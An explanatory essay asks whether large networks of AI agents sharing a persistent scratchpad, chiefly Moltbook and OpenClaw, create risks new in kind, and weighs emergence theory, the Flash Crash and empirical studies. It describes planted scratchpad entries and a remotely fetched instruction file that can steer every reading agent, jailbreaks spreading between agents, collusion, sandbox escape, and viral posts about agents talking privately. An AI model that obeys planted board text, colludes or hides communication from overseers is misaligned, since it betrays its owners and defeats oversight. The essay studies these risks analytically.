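# Do large networks of AI agents with a shared scratchpad create new kinds of risk?

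## What is a shared scratchpad for AI agents, and why did it cause alarm?

A shared scratchpad is a store of text that many AI agents can read and write, and that remains after any one of them stops running. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act over many steps. A shared scratchpad can be as simple as a folder of notes that several coding agents use. Moltbook, a far larger one, opened in public in late January 2026. It was a discussion site that looked like Reddit, and only agents were supposed to post on it. Within days Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, warned that the effects of so many agents reading and writing in one place would be very hard to foresee. Critics replied that the agents had no real plans or goals, and that people were mistaking imitation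 for something more. The more general question is whether many agents with a shared memory can go wrong in ways that a single agent cannot.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file or send an email. It also carries nothing over from one exchange to the next, because its weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same however much people use it. Ordinary software makes up for these limits. It sends the model a text containing instructions, the task, and a list of tools with directions for requesting them. If the model's reply contains a request for a tool, such as one that fetches a web page, the software carries it out, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole thing back. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

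Everything the model can take into account during a step has to fit in that text, which has a maximum length called the context window. When a long job exceeds that limit, the software must cut older material or replace it with a summary, and details are lost. One of the most popular early posts on Moltbook was about this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an agent explained in Chinese that it had registered a second account on the site because its first had dropped out of its context, and it asked the other agents for better ways of coping.

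The usual remedy is for the agent to keep notes. OpenClaw, the assistant software behind many of the accounts on Moltbook, stores an agent's memory as plain text files in the agent's working folder (OpenClaw, *Memory*, 2026). One of them is a daily log, which the agent adds to as it works; it later reads back the pages for today and yesterday. Nothing else persists; OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says "there is no hidden state". Anyone who can change these files can therefore change what the agent does next.

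### From private notes to a common store

A scratchpad is shared when more than one agent can write in it. Suppose an agent working for one person finds on Monday that a website rejects requests unless they come ten seconds apart, and it posts this tip in the shared file before its run ends. On Thursday, another person's agent, working on an unrelated task, reads the file. The tip enters its context window alongside its owner's instructions and can affect everything the model writes from then on. The second agent has no record that the first ever existed, and neither owner arranged for the tip to be passed on. A tip that was wrong, or that somebody planted, would spread the same way, and the second agent might post it again in different words.

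Without a shared scratchpad, a thousand agents are a thousand separate trials, and a developer who studies a few of them closely learns a good deal about the rest. With a shared scratchpad, what each agent reads depends on what the others wrote, so testing one agent by itself leaves out part of its input. Second-order effects are those that come from agents reacting to one another's output, rather than from one agent's own actions.

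A shared scratchpad also makes it easier to connect many agents. Direct messaging among *n* agents has to provide for *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 11 billion for 150,000 agents. A scratchpad needs only one connection per agent, and agents started later can read the messages already on it.

Computer scientists were already using this design in the 1970s, when Lee Erman, Raj Reddy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program for understanding spoken queries with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. They divided the work among separate programs called knowledge sources, each with a narrow task. One proposed syllables from sounds, another proposed words from syllables, and another predicted which words could come next. Knowledge sources did not call each other directly. Instead, each reacted to entries on a shared data structure, the blackboard, and added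 its own guesses with a credibility rating, so a guess about grammar could help identify a word that was unclear from the sound. Moltbook's agents also share a board, but the Hearsay-II team had more control over theirs. They wrote every knowledge source, fixed in advance what kinds of entry could appear, and used a scheduler to choose which program ran next. On an open board like Moltbook, strangers supply the agents, an entry can be any text, and there is no scheduler.

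The other precedent comes from insects. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that termites can build large, orderly nests without a leader or a plan because each worker responds to what has already been built. When a worker drops a pellet of soil, others become more likely to drop theirs in the same place. The heap grows into a pillar, and neighbouring pillars become an arch. Grassé named this stigmergy, from the Greek words for a mark or goad and for work. It matters here because it shows that a group can coordinate without any member having a plan or a representation of the result. The same kind of mechanism can also go wrong. Army ants that lose the main trail sometimes follow one another's scent in a circle until they die. Evolution shaped termites' responses until they produced a usable nest, but no comparable process has shaped how language models respond to each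 other's posts, so the analogy leaves open how much unplanned coordination to expect from agents.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw at launch

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger. It was about two months old when Moltbook appeared, and had already been called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the owner's own computer, so it can work directly with the owner's files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). Owners extend it with "skills", bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that users share with each other.

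Moltbook spread as one of these skills. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with his own OpenClaw agent, and according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, they started only days before it became famous. CGTN (2026) dated the launch to Thursday, 29 January. The next day the software developer Simon Willison published the clearest contemporary description of how it worked, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026). The owner sent the agent a link to an instruction file on the site. The agent read the file, installed the skill and registered an account through the site's programming interface. Each agent was also instructed to get "claimed" by its owner, which meant sending the owner a link and having the owner post a verification message on X. When Willison looked, the home page showed totals of 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and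 22,046 comments.

Agents returned to Moltbook because of an OpenClaw timer called the heartbeat, which wakes the agent at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. The default interval was thirty minutes in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a version of the documentation from two weeks before Moltbook opened. Moltbook's instructions had the agent add an item to its own heartbeat checklist, which was to fetch a file from Moltbook and follow it if at least four hours had passed since the last visit. (Another, undated copy of the instructions has thirty minutes instead.) Willison remarked that users had better hope the site's owner stayed honest and that nobody broke in. Whoever controlled the file could affect all the agents at once, separately from the influence that agents had on one another through their posts.

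In principle, owners kept a good deal of control. They could change the heartbeat interval or turn the heartbeat off, and they could tell the agent what to post. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, assumed that some owners let their agents post about whatever came up, some set a topic, and some dictated the exact words. He doubted that dictation could account for most of the posts, because comments were arriving too fast for people to have dictated them all, and his own agent produced similar comments when he asked it to take part. But he thought any particularly striking post might have started with a human.

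The site was also poorly secured. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could obtain any agent's credentials, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had been able to edit any existing post. Until Nagli helped Moltbook fix the flaws, an agent reading the site could not be sure that another agent had written a given post, or that nobody had changed it since.

### What Karpathy wrote

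Karpathy wrote two quite different posts about Moltbook. In the first, which spread worldwide, he called the activity there "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently" ("takeoff" is the field's word for a runaway acceleration in AI progress). He wrote that people's agents were organising themselves on a Reddit-like site and even discussing how to speak privately. Platformer later reported that the screenshots he quoted were fake, and that several viral posts about private communication appeared to be promoting commercial services.

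The second post, published by 1 February, answered people who accused him of overhyping the site. He conceded that much of the activity was spam, scams and slop, and that many posts were fakes that people had prompted to turn attention into advertising money. He also acknowledged that people had set language models talking to each other in a loop before. He called the site a "dumpster fire" and, as Futurism also reported, told people not to run the software on their computers. He had run his own agent in an isolated computing environment and was still scared.

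Karpathy then argued, in a passage reproduced in the roundup *Welcome to Moltbook*, that nobody had ever seen this many agents, 150,000 by his figure, connected through "a global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad". The scratchpad was global because anyone's agent could join, persistent because posts stayed up after the agents that wrote them had stopped running, and agent-first because its designer meant software to read and write it while people looked on. Karpathy wrote that each agent was by now fairly capable and brought its own context, data, knowledge, tools and instructions. He asked readers to consider the trend rather than the current state. As agents improve and multiply, he wrote, the "second order effects of agent networks that share scratchpads are very difficult to anticipate".

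He did name some effects he thought possible:

- Viruses made of text, which spread from agent to agent.
- "Gain of function" on jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a piece of text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The phrase comes from virology, and presumably he meant that jailbreaks would grow stronger as agents passed them around.
- Strange attractor states, meaning patterns that a group of agents falls into and then stays in. Alexander mentions a small-scale case that Anthropic has acknowledged: two copies of its model Claude, left to talk about anything they like, drift into discussing cosmic bliss.
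- Highly correlated activity, like that of a botnet (a large set of hijacked computers acting together).
- Delusions or psychosis, in agents and in humans.

Karpathy's post is more careful than its reputation. He wrote that he didn't really know whether a coordinated "skynet", the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films, would emerge. The only outcome he treated as certain was a computer security nightmare at scale. He conceded that he might be overhyping what people could see that day, but insisted that he was not overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle. The post is therefore a forecast about later networks, so faked posts on Moltbook do little to refute it. That also makes it hard to test, and he gave no probabilities or dates and didn't explain how any item on the list would come about.

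His figure of 150,000 should be discounted, though it is unclear by how much. It matches the site's own count of registered agents, which turned out to be a poor guide to how many agents were working. By 5 February the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, and Nagli said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. Even if each of those 17,000 owners ran just one working agent, the network would have been far larger than earlier experiments. The best-known of these, the 2023 Smallville project at Stanford and Google, had 25 agents. "Unprecedented" is therefore probably still accurate for the number of agents with access to the store, but not necessarily for how much they did with it.

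### Clark's version

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar case on 1 February in his newsletter, Import AI. He has an interest in the matter because Anthropic's Claude powered many of the agents on the site. Clark's *Into the mist* compared Moltbook to a "wright brothers demo", meaning a crude machine that shows something can be done. He wrote that earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, and that this was the first to combine scale with the messiness of the real world.

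Clark is more specific than Karpathy about what a shared memory might do. He described sites like Moltbook as a giant scratchpad for reading and writing, and asked how agents might come to use it to influence "blank slate" agents arriving for the first time and to coordinate on a large scale. Influencing a new agent takes very little, because it has no history with the site and whatever earlier agents wrote there becomes part of its context on the first visit. This is the Monday-and-Thursday case above, with thousands of writers. Coordination requires more, because several agents have to act on the same text in ways that fit together.

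He also raised a slower route, in which someone could filter the site for its richest discussions, or for posts that solved real problems, and train future models on the result. Those models might then join the site themselves. The text would then outlast the agents that wrote it, both on the board and in the weights of later models, and deleting the post would not remove it from those weights. His other questions concerned money (agents trading in a currency of their own, or paying people to do tasks) and control. He argued that once freely downloadable models are good enough to run such agents, the companies that sell access to models can no longer rein the agents in.

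Clark raised these as questions and offered no findings. One reader of the newsletter said that he ran the bot behind a highly upvoted Moltbook post, and that it was a simple script with no general ability to act and very little understanding of the site. He attributed the votes to bad engineering. In a reply on Import AI, the writer, apparently Clark, accepted the point about engineering but said it did not change much. He was interested in the idea of a shared site where agents read and write text, and he expected this to lead to emergent effects eventually. Emergence here means a pattern in a group that its members do not show individually and that is hard to predict from them. Another commenter objected that most of what was on the site was not especially emergent, because the agents did not usually pay attention to each other.

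Others argue that the posts themselves were no cause for alarm. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) take this position in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told Huamani that models trained on Reddit threads and on science fiction about AI will write Reddit comments full of science fiction about AI when someone tells them to post on Moltbook. On this view, the agents had no goals to coordinate around, and the only real problem was the website's poor security.

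## What would make a risk new in kind rather than larger?

A risk is new in kind only if it depends on the agents affecting one another. Karpathy predicted second-order effects and Clark expected emergent ones, but neither explained how to tell these from the effects of having many more agents. For example, if one agent in a thousand deletes its owner's files by mistake, a million agents will delete a thousand people's files. That is a serious problem, but a developer could have predicted it by testing single agents, and fixing the agent would fix it.

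### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence, and only the strong kind is mysterious. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, takes the strong sense from Timothy O'Connor, in which a whole has a property that none of its parts has, and this property acts directly on the parts, beyond anything the parts do to each other. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and knew of no thriving scientific research that relied on it. People can worry about Moltbook without believing in strong emergence, which in a network of AI agents would mean something like a group mind that changed what an agent writes by some route other than the text in its context window.

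Weak emergence requires much less. Bedau's definition covers any system of parts with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A feature of the whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from that rule and the system's external conditions (its starting state and any outside input), "but only by simulation", which means running the system, or a copy of it, step by step to find out what it will do.

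His simplest example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. Yet one pattern of just five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles in an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to play the game through.

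In an agent network, the parts are the agents, and the rule is how the model and its software turn a context window into the next action. Everything the network does follows from that rule and from outside inputs, such as owners' requests, web pages and the random element in how a model picks its words. Karpathy's claim that the effects are very hard to anticipate could be true even if each agent only predicts text, because cells in the Game of Life do even less and can still produce patterns that are hard to predict.

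Weak emergence is also common in complex systems, according to Bedau, so an emergent effect is not necessarily dangerous. It can also be predictable in some respects. For example, researchers can run many random grids to estimate the probability that one will produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. They could study agent networks through repeated trials too, but each trial would have to reproduce the outside inputs, and on an open site like Moltbook those come from strangers.

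Agent networks may not meet Bedau's definition, because it concerns what anyone could derive in principle. Nobody has shown that no shortcut exists, and some surprises may just reflect how little people have studied these networks. They fit better under the looser definition in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Varieties of Emergence*, where a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds that the large-scale behaviour must also be compressible, meaning that one can describe it more briefly than by listing what every part did. This condition helps to rule out mere noise.

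### Does scale change behaviour?

*More Is Different* (1972), by the physicist Philip Anderson, gives the classic argument that adding more of the same can change what a system does. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that one can start from those laws and work out how large collections behave. His central idea was broken symmetry. The laws that govern atoms favour no particular position in space, but when enough atoms cool into a crystal, they settle into regular rows with gaps between them, a pattern that a single atom can't have. The argument doesn't establish how many agents it would take to produce such a change. It also depends on the parts interacting, so it doesn't apply to a million agents that never read each other's output.

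AI researchers have had a similar argument about larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these sudden gains in ability came from how researchers scored the models.

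All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a chunk of text, such as a digit or a short word) and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it scores *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, but the average number of wrong tokens falls from five to two, one and 0.1. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens in the arithmetic of GPT-3 models, they found smooth improvement instead of a jump. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

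Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps never happen. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

The warning applies to networks too, because many of the feared harms are all-or-nothing. For example, an agent either escapes its sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to limit what it can reach) or doesn't. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance, *q*, of escaping, and the agents never interact, the chance that at least one of *n* agents escapes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That is 0.1% for one agent, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. To a company that had only ever run a few agents at a time, escapes would seem to begin suddenly when it scaled up. The company might blame the network,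 even though the agents had no contact with each other.

### Three tests

The *isolation test* addresses that case by checking whether the harm appears in a network but not among the same number of isolated agents, which run at the same time but cannot read one another's output. Both groups must have the same computing budget because agents that share a board may also run for longer, and the extra computing could explain the difference.

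A made-up example shows how much sharing discoveries could matter. Suppose a break-in takes three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making any given one. A single agent then has a 1 in a million chance of making all three, so if a thousand agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. If they post what they find to a shared scratchpad, all three discoveries will almost certainly end up there. Some agent still has to read them, believe them and put them together, and whether real agents do this is an empirical question.

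The *prediction test* is whether tests of one agent can predict the harm. In a fair test, the tester can watch the agent work alone and also show it messages that other agents might post. If this reveals the problem, the network has added a new input, but developers can deal with it through ordinary testing. This method fails when the messages that trigger the harm appear only after many rounds of agents answering one another, and no tester would have thought to write them.

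A risk meets the *safeguard test* if safeguards applied to each agent separately fail to stop the harm. These safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving each agent its own sandbox, and having a monitor read one agent's output at a time. They can fail when each agent's conduct looks acceptable but their combined actions cause harm. Then the people who run the individual agents cannot solve the problem by themselves, and whoever runs the shared store has to act.

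The isolation test determines whether a risk is new in kind, while the other two indicate how hard it will be to manage. A risk can be large without being new in kind. Correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake because they share a model, a prompt or a source, could do enormous damage, but isolated copies would make the same mistake.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

A stock market crash involving trading programs far simpler than language models shows how the tests work. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered most of the loss. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities, published the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, that September. MarketWatch reproduced an edited version of its summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

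At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Mother Jones (2010) and others named the company as Waddell & Reed. Its program was set to keep sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell extremely fast, probably bought the first batches. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon began selling too, and then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In about fifteen seconds, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini had fallen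 more than 5% in four and a half minutes when an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

Trading volume served as a crude shared record. Every program added to it by trading, and the fund's program set its pace by it.

The timing of the sales partly substitutes for the isolation test, since nobody could rerun the day with the programs kept apart. By the low point at 2:45, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so over the next few minutes, while prices were rising rapidly. Heavy selling by this one program was therefore not enough to make the price collapse, which also depended on how everyone else was reacting at the time. The regulators also compared the day with an earlier occasion, when the same company took more than five hours to sell the first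 75,000 contracts of a large order. This is weaker evidence, because on that occasion the company used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

The result of the prediction test is mixed. A careful tester might have noticed that the fund's program ignored price, and worried about it. But the depth of the fall depended on everyone else in the market, and *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the E-Mini, counts 15,422 traders that day, only 16 of them high-frequency. *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”* (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011) reconstructed the main events in a large computer model and ran nine simulations to find out whether price limits would have helped. One would expect to need such simulations if the crash was weakly emergent.

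The safeguard test gives the most striking result, because firms' separate safeguards made the crash in individual shares worse. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, which is prudent for any one firm. On 6 May many of these systems paused at around the same time, and a significant number of firms then withdrew altogether. This left almost no real offers in some shares, and trades went through at placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades. By contrast, the five-second pause covered everyone trading the E-Mini, and CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited it with giving traders time to enter new orders. Regulators soon began a pilot scheme that paused trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Still, a price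 limit on the fund's own program, a safeguard on a single participant, might have prevented much of the trouble.

People have disputed the official account. Waddell & Reed said that it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing. But these disputes are mainly about what started the crash, and prices fell so far because of how other traders and programs reacted. The dispute matters more for the safeguard test, since stopping one trader might have been enough to prevent the crash.

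Like Grassé's termites, the trading programs together produced something that none of them had planned. A network of agents could therefore be dangerous even if its agents have no real plans, as critics said of Moltbook's. But the crash is poor evidence of how likely a similar outcome is with language models, because trading programs respond to each other within fractions of a second and spend real money with every action.

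### What can go wrong among many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether people intend them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two coding agents overwrite each other's work. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as when rival shops' pricing programs keep prices high. A shared scratchpad should reduce miscoordination, but it also makes collusion easier. The message boards that OpenAI's agents built in 2026 are probably closest to collusion.

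They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. A shared scratchpad bears on all seven, though unequally.

| Risk factor | Meaning in Hammond and colleagues | Bearing of a shared scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their connections can greatly change the group's behaviour | Strong: one entry can reach every agent, and errors can pass from agent to agent |
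| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops | Strong: agents read posts that were themselves reactions to earlier posts |
| Emergent agency | New goals or capabilities can arise from combining harmless parts | Strong: agents can combine partial results |
| Multi-agent security | Multi-agent systems bring new threats and vulnerabilities | Strong: anyone who can write to the store can reach its readers |
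| Information asymmetries | Private information can lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict | Mixed: honest posts reduce the problem, but a deceptive post gets a large audience |
| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot make credible promises or build reputations miss out on mutual gains | Mixed: a lasting record helps, if agents can verify who wrote it |
| Selection pressures | Training, and people's choices of which agents to use, can favour bad behaviour | Slower: it matters if popular posts end up in training data, as Clark suggested |

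A risk on this list is not necessarily new in kind, because Hammond and colleagues include risks that are merely much harder to handle with many agents. They also note that the factors may overlap. Their best argument that better single agents will not be enough is that two agents can each serve their owners faithfully and still end up in conflict if the owners' interests diverge. They also complained in 2025 that developers were still building and testing AI systems in isolation, even though those systems would soon be interacting. Testing systems separately cannot show how they behave in a network, which the isolation test needs for its comparison.

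## What did the agents on Moltbook do?

Nobody has compared Moltbook with a version in which the agents couldn't read each other's posts, so we can't use the isolation test to tell whether the network mattered there. Researchers have instead searched the public record for signs that the agents affected one another. They mostly found agents posting without engaging with what others had said. It was also often impossible to tell whether an agent, a person or a simple script had written a given post.

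### A burst and a long decline

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record, collected through the site's public programming interface from 27 January to 6 October 2026. It contains 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments from 184,909 agents. The site had reported over 1.5 million registered agents, so only about 12% of them ever posted or commented.

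Around 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week of the launch, but that number later fell by more than 90%. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) followed the site for its first 40 days, to 9 March. By the end of that period, 92.7% of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times had been silent for more than two days, although agents are supposed to check the site every few hours.

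Moltbook was already in decline when Meta bought it in March 2026, and Meta did not reverse the decline. In early October the site still received roughly 10,000 posts and tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues had counted 1.3 million posts by 9 March, so probably about two-thirds of the 4.2 million posts date from after the purchase. Most other studies cover only the first days or weeks, when the site was at its busiest and strangest.

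Spam is a problem in all of this data. De Marzo and colleagues found 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These posts were less than 1% of the total but held about 10 million comments, around half of those collected. The team excluded these posts from its analysis.

### Where Moltbook resembled a human forum

With the spam removed, many of the totals resemble those on human social networks. A few posts drew very large discussions, while most drew few or no comments. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the number of posts with *n* comments falls off roughly as *n*^−2.2. Earlier research on Reddit found exponents between −1.7 and −1.9, so very large discussions were somewhat rarer on Moltbook. The rate of new comments on a post was roughly inversely proportional to its age, so a ten-hour-old post received comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old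 post. Researchers had reported the same pattern on Twitter, and on Moltbook it held for posts from every month between February and August.

On Reddit, average upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook they grew as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion ten times as large had only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out downvotes, the author's standing, contentious topics and the timing of the count as explanations. Zerhoudi and colleagues blame the checklist that agents fetched from the site, which listed commenting as a step but for a long time did not list upvoting. That may well be why votes were scarce, but it doesn't explain the exponent. If agents were equally reluctant to upvote in every discussion, upvotes would fall by the same proportion at every size and the exponent would still be 1.

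Reply chains were also short. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain was typically three replies, almost regardless of the total number of comments.

The similarities to human forums are weak evidence that agents influenced each other. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, points out that similar patterns also arise in systems that aren't social. If a site shows popular posts first, those posts will become more popular. This is a second-order effect of a sort, since one agent's vote changes what the next agent sees, but it only requires agents to respond to whatever is at the top of the page.

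### Replies without conversation

Holtz looked for stronger signs of social behaviour in the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Comments had a mean depth of 1.07, where a direct reply to a post has depth 1 and a reply to that reply has depth 2, and 93.5% of comments never received a reply. When agent A had replied to agent B, B had also replied to A at some point in 19.7% of cases, compared with 30% to 70% in the human social networks he cites. Of all messages, 34.1% were exact copies of other messages, and 16.1% came from just seven templates, several of which advertised cryptocurrency.

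Later data give even lower figures for reciprocity. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3%, and Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found 1.1% for the first two weeks. Li's figure is probably too low, because Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of the comments and couldn't distinguish a return reply missing from the data from one that was never written. But Zerhoudi and colleagues had far more of the comments, 6.7 million, and their figure is still well below the 22% that earlier researchers found for mutual following on Twitter.

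Zerhoudi and colleagues found little back-and-forth by other measures too. In 85.6% of the threads that had comments, no comment received a reply. Posters commented in only 8.6% of their own threads, compared with about 30–40% on Reddit. No one commented on 59.6% of posts, though in Holtz's data from Moltbook's first days the figure was only 5.4%.

Some of their other evidence is less convincing. The median time to a first comment was 55 seconds, which they treat as a sign of automated responders that don't read the post. But a language model can read a post and write a reply in seconds, and if 10,000 agents each visit once every four hours, one arrives every 1.5 seconds on average. We would therefore expect fast first comments even if every agent read carefully.

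They also report that comments shared very few words with the posts above them, with an overlap of 3.2% in one place and 0.69% in another. The measure divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both, so a comment of 15 distinct words under a post of 150 distinct words could score at most 10%, even if every word came from the post. A more informative test used a model trained to recognise arguments in human debates and social media. It detected no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases and outright disagreement in 0.01%, so these agents are unlikely to correct each other's mistakes.

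### Did agents change what other agents wrote?

An agent could read a post without replying and still write differently afterwards, so shallow threads don't rule out influence. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested for this more directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, using 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February. They used a model to convert each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They could then measure whether an agent's posts became more or less similar in meaning to other text.

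Their first test was whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of, for example, ten, and found the average embedding of the 30% of posts with the highest scores in each group and of the 30% with the lowest. They then checked where the agent's next group of posts lay. If *d* is the distance between two averages, the agent's net progress was

[*d*(next, lowest) − *d*(current, lowest)] − [*d*(next, highest) − *d*(current, highest)].

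This measure is positive if the agent moved towards what had scored well and away from what hadn't. To see what chance alone would produce, the team shuffled the scores among the posts and recalculated it. The real values centred on zero and almost perfectly overlapped the shuffled ones.

In the second test, the team checked whether agents' posts became more like the posts they commented on. They compared each post that an agent commented on with about twenty of the agent's own posts from before the comment and twenty from after. On average, the later posts were no more similar to it than the earlier ones, and the results looked much the same when the team replaced the post with a random one from the same day.

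The same team looked for leaders by scoring agents every day with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on its posts. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. The team also put up 45 posts asking which users were most influential or which posts were most notable. Thirty received no comments, and only one received recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts.

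Li and colleagues conclude that the agents interacted without influencing each other. That seems right for the topics and style of posts over less than two weeks. But their tests could easily miss the kind of influence that matters most for safety. If an agent installed a malicious program because of a post it read, then went back to writing about its usual subjects, its average embedding would hardly change. The second test also counts an agent as having seen a post only if the agent commented on it.

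*The Moltbook Files* (2026), however, cites research in which agents shifted their content towards patterns that attracted upvotes. Li and colleagues themselves saw thousands of posts creating cryptocurrency-like tokens. They took this as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when posting brings a reward, though it could equally mean that the agents' owners wanted tokens.

### Who was posting?

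Wiz counted about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 registered accounts each. The site's security flaws had exposed the agents' credentials, so even a genuine agent's history might include posts that strangers made through its account. The site had no limit on how fast one person could post and no check that a language model was involved.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people. An agent that runs only on its heartbeat timer should post fairly regularly, while people prompt agents at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts three times in ten minutes and then again two days later scores above 1.

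His data ran to 10 February and included 226,938 posts. The method needs at least five posts from an account, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had that many. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which he counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he counted as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were unclear.

These figures shouldn't be used as estimates of how much of Moltbook was real, though they have been. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, with no human involved, and posts on a fraction *p* of its visits. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. Ning Li's method would also tend to mislabel scripts with irregular timing as human. In the data that Zerhoudi and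 colleagues collected, 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end had irregular timing, often with bursts less than a second apart. The researchers took this as a clear sign of automation.

He had no accounts that he knew to be autonomous or human-run, so he checked the method using the restart after the security breach, when the site had been offline and every agent needed new credentials. He reports that irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. But elsewhere he attributes a jump in regular accounts after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents coming back before the humans did. His dates are also inconsistent. He gives the outage as 44 hours, but the start and end times he lists are nearly 68 hours apart. By those times the site was still down on 2 February, when Li and colleagues counted 19,753 agents interacting. The restart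 was probably a day earlier than he says, which would change which accounts count as early returners.

His best-known conclusion is that no viral phenomenon on Moltbook began with a clearly autonomous agent. He traced six of them, including the claims of consciousness, the manifestos against humanity and "Crustafarianism", a joke religion about lobsters and moulting. For four of the six, he could classify the first account to post by its timing, and none of those accounts was in the autonomous group. But that group contained only 15.3% of the accounts he classified, so four accounts drawn at random would all fall outside it about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

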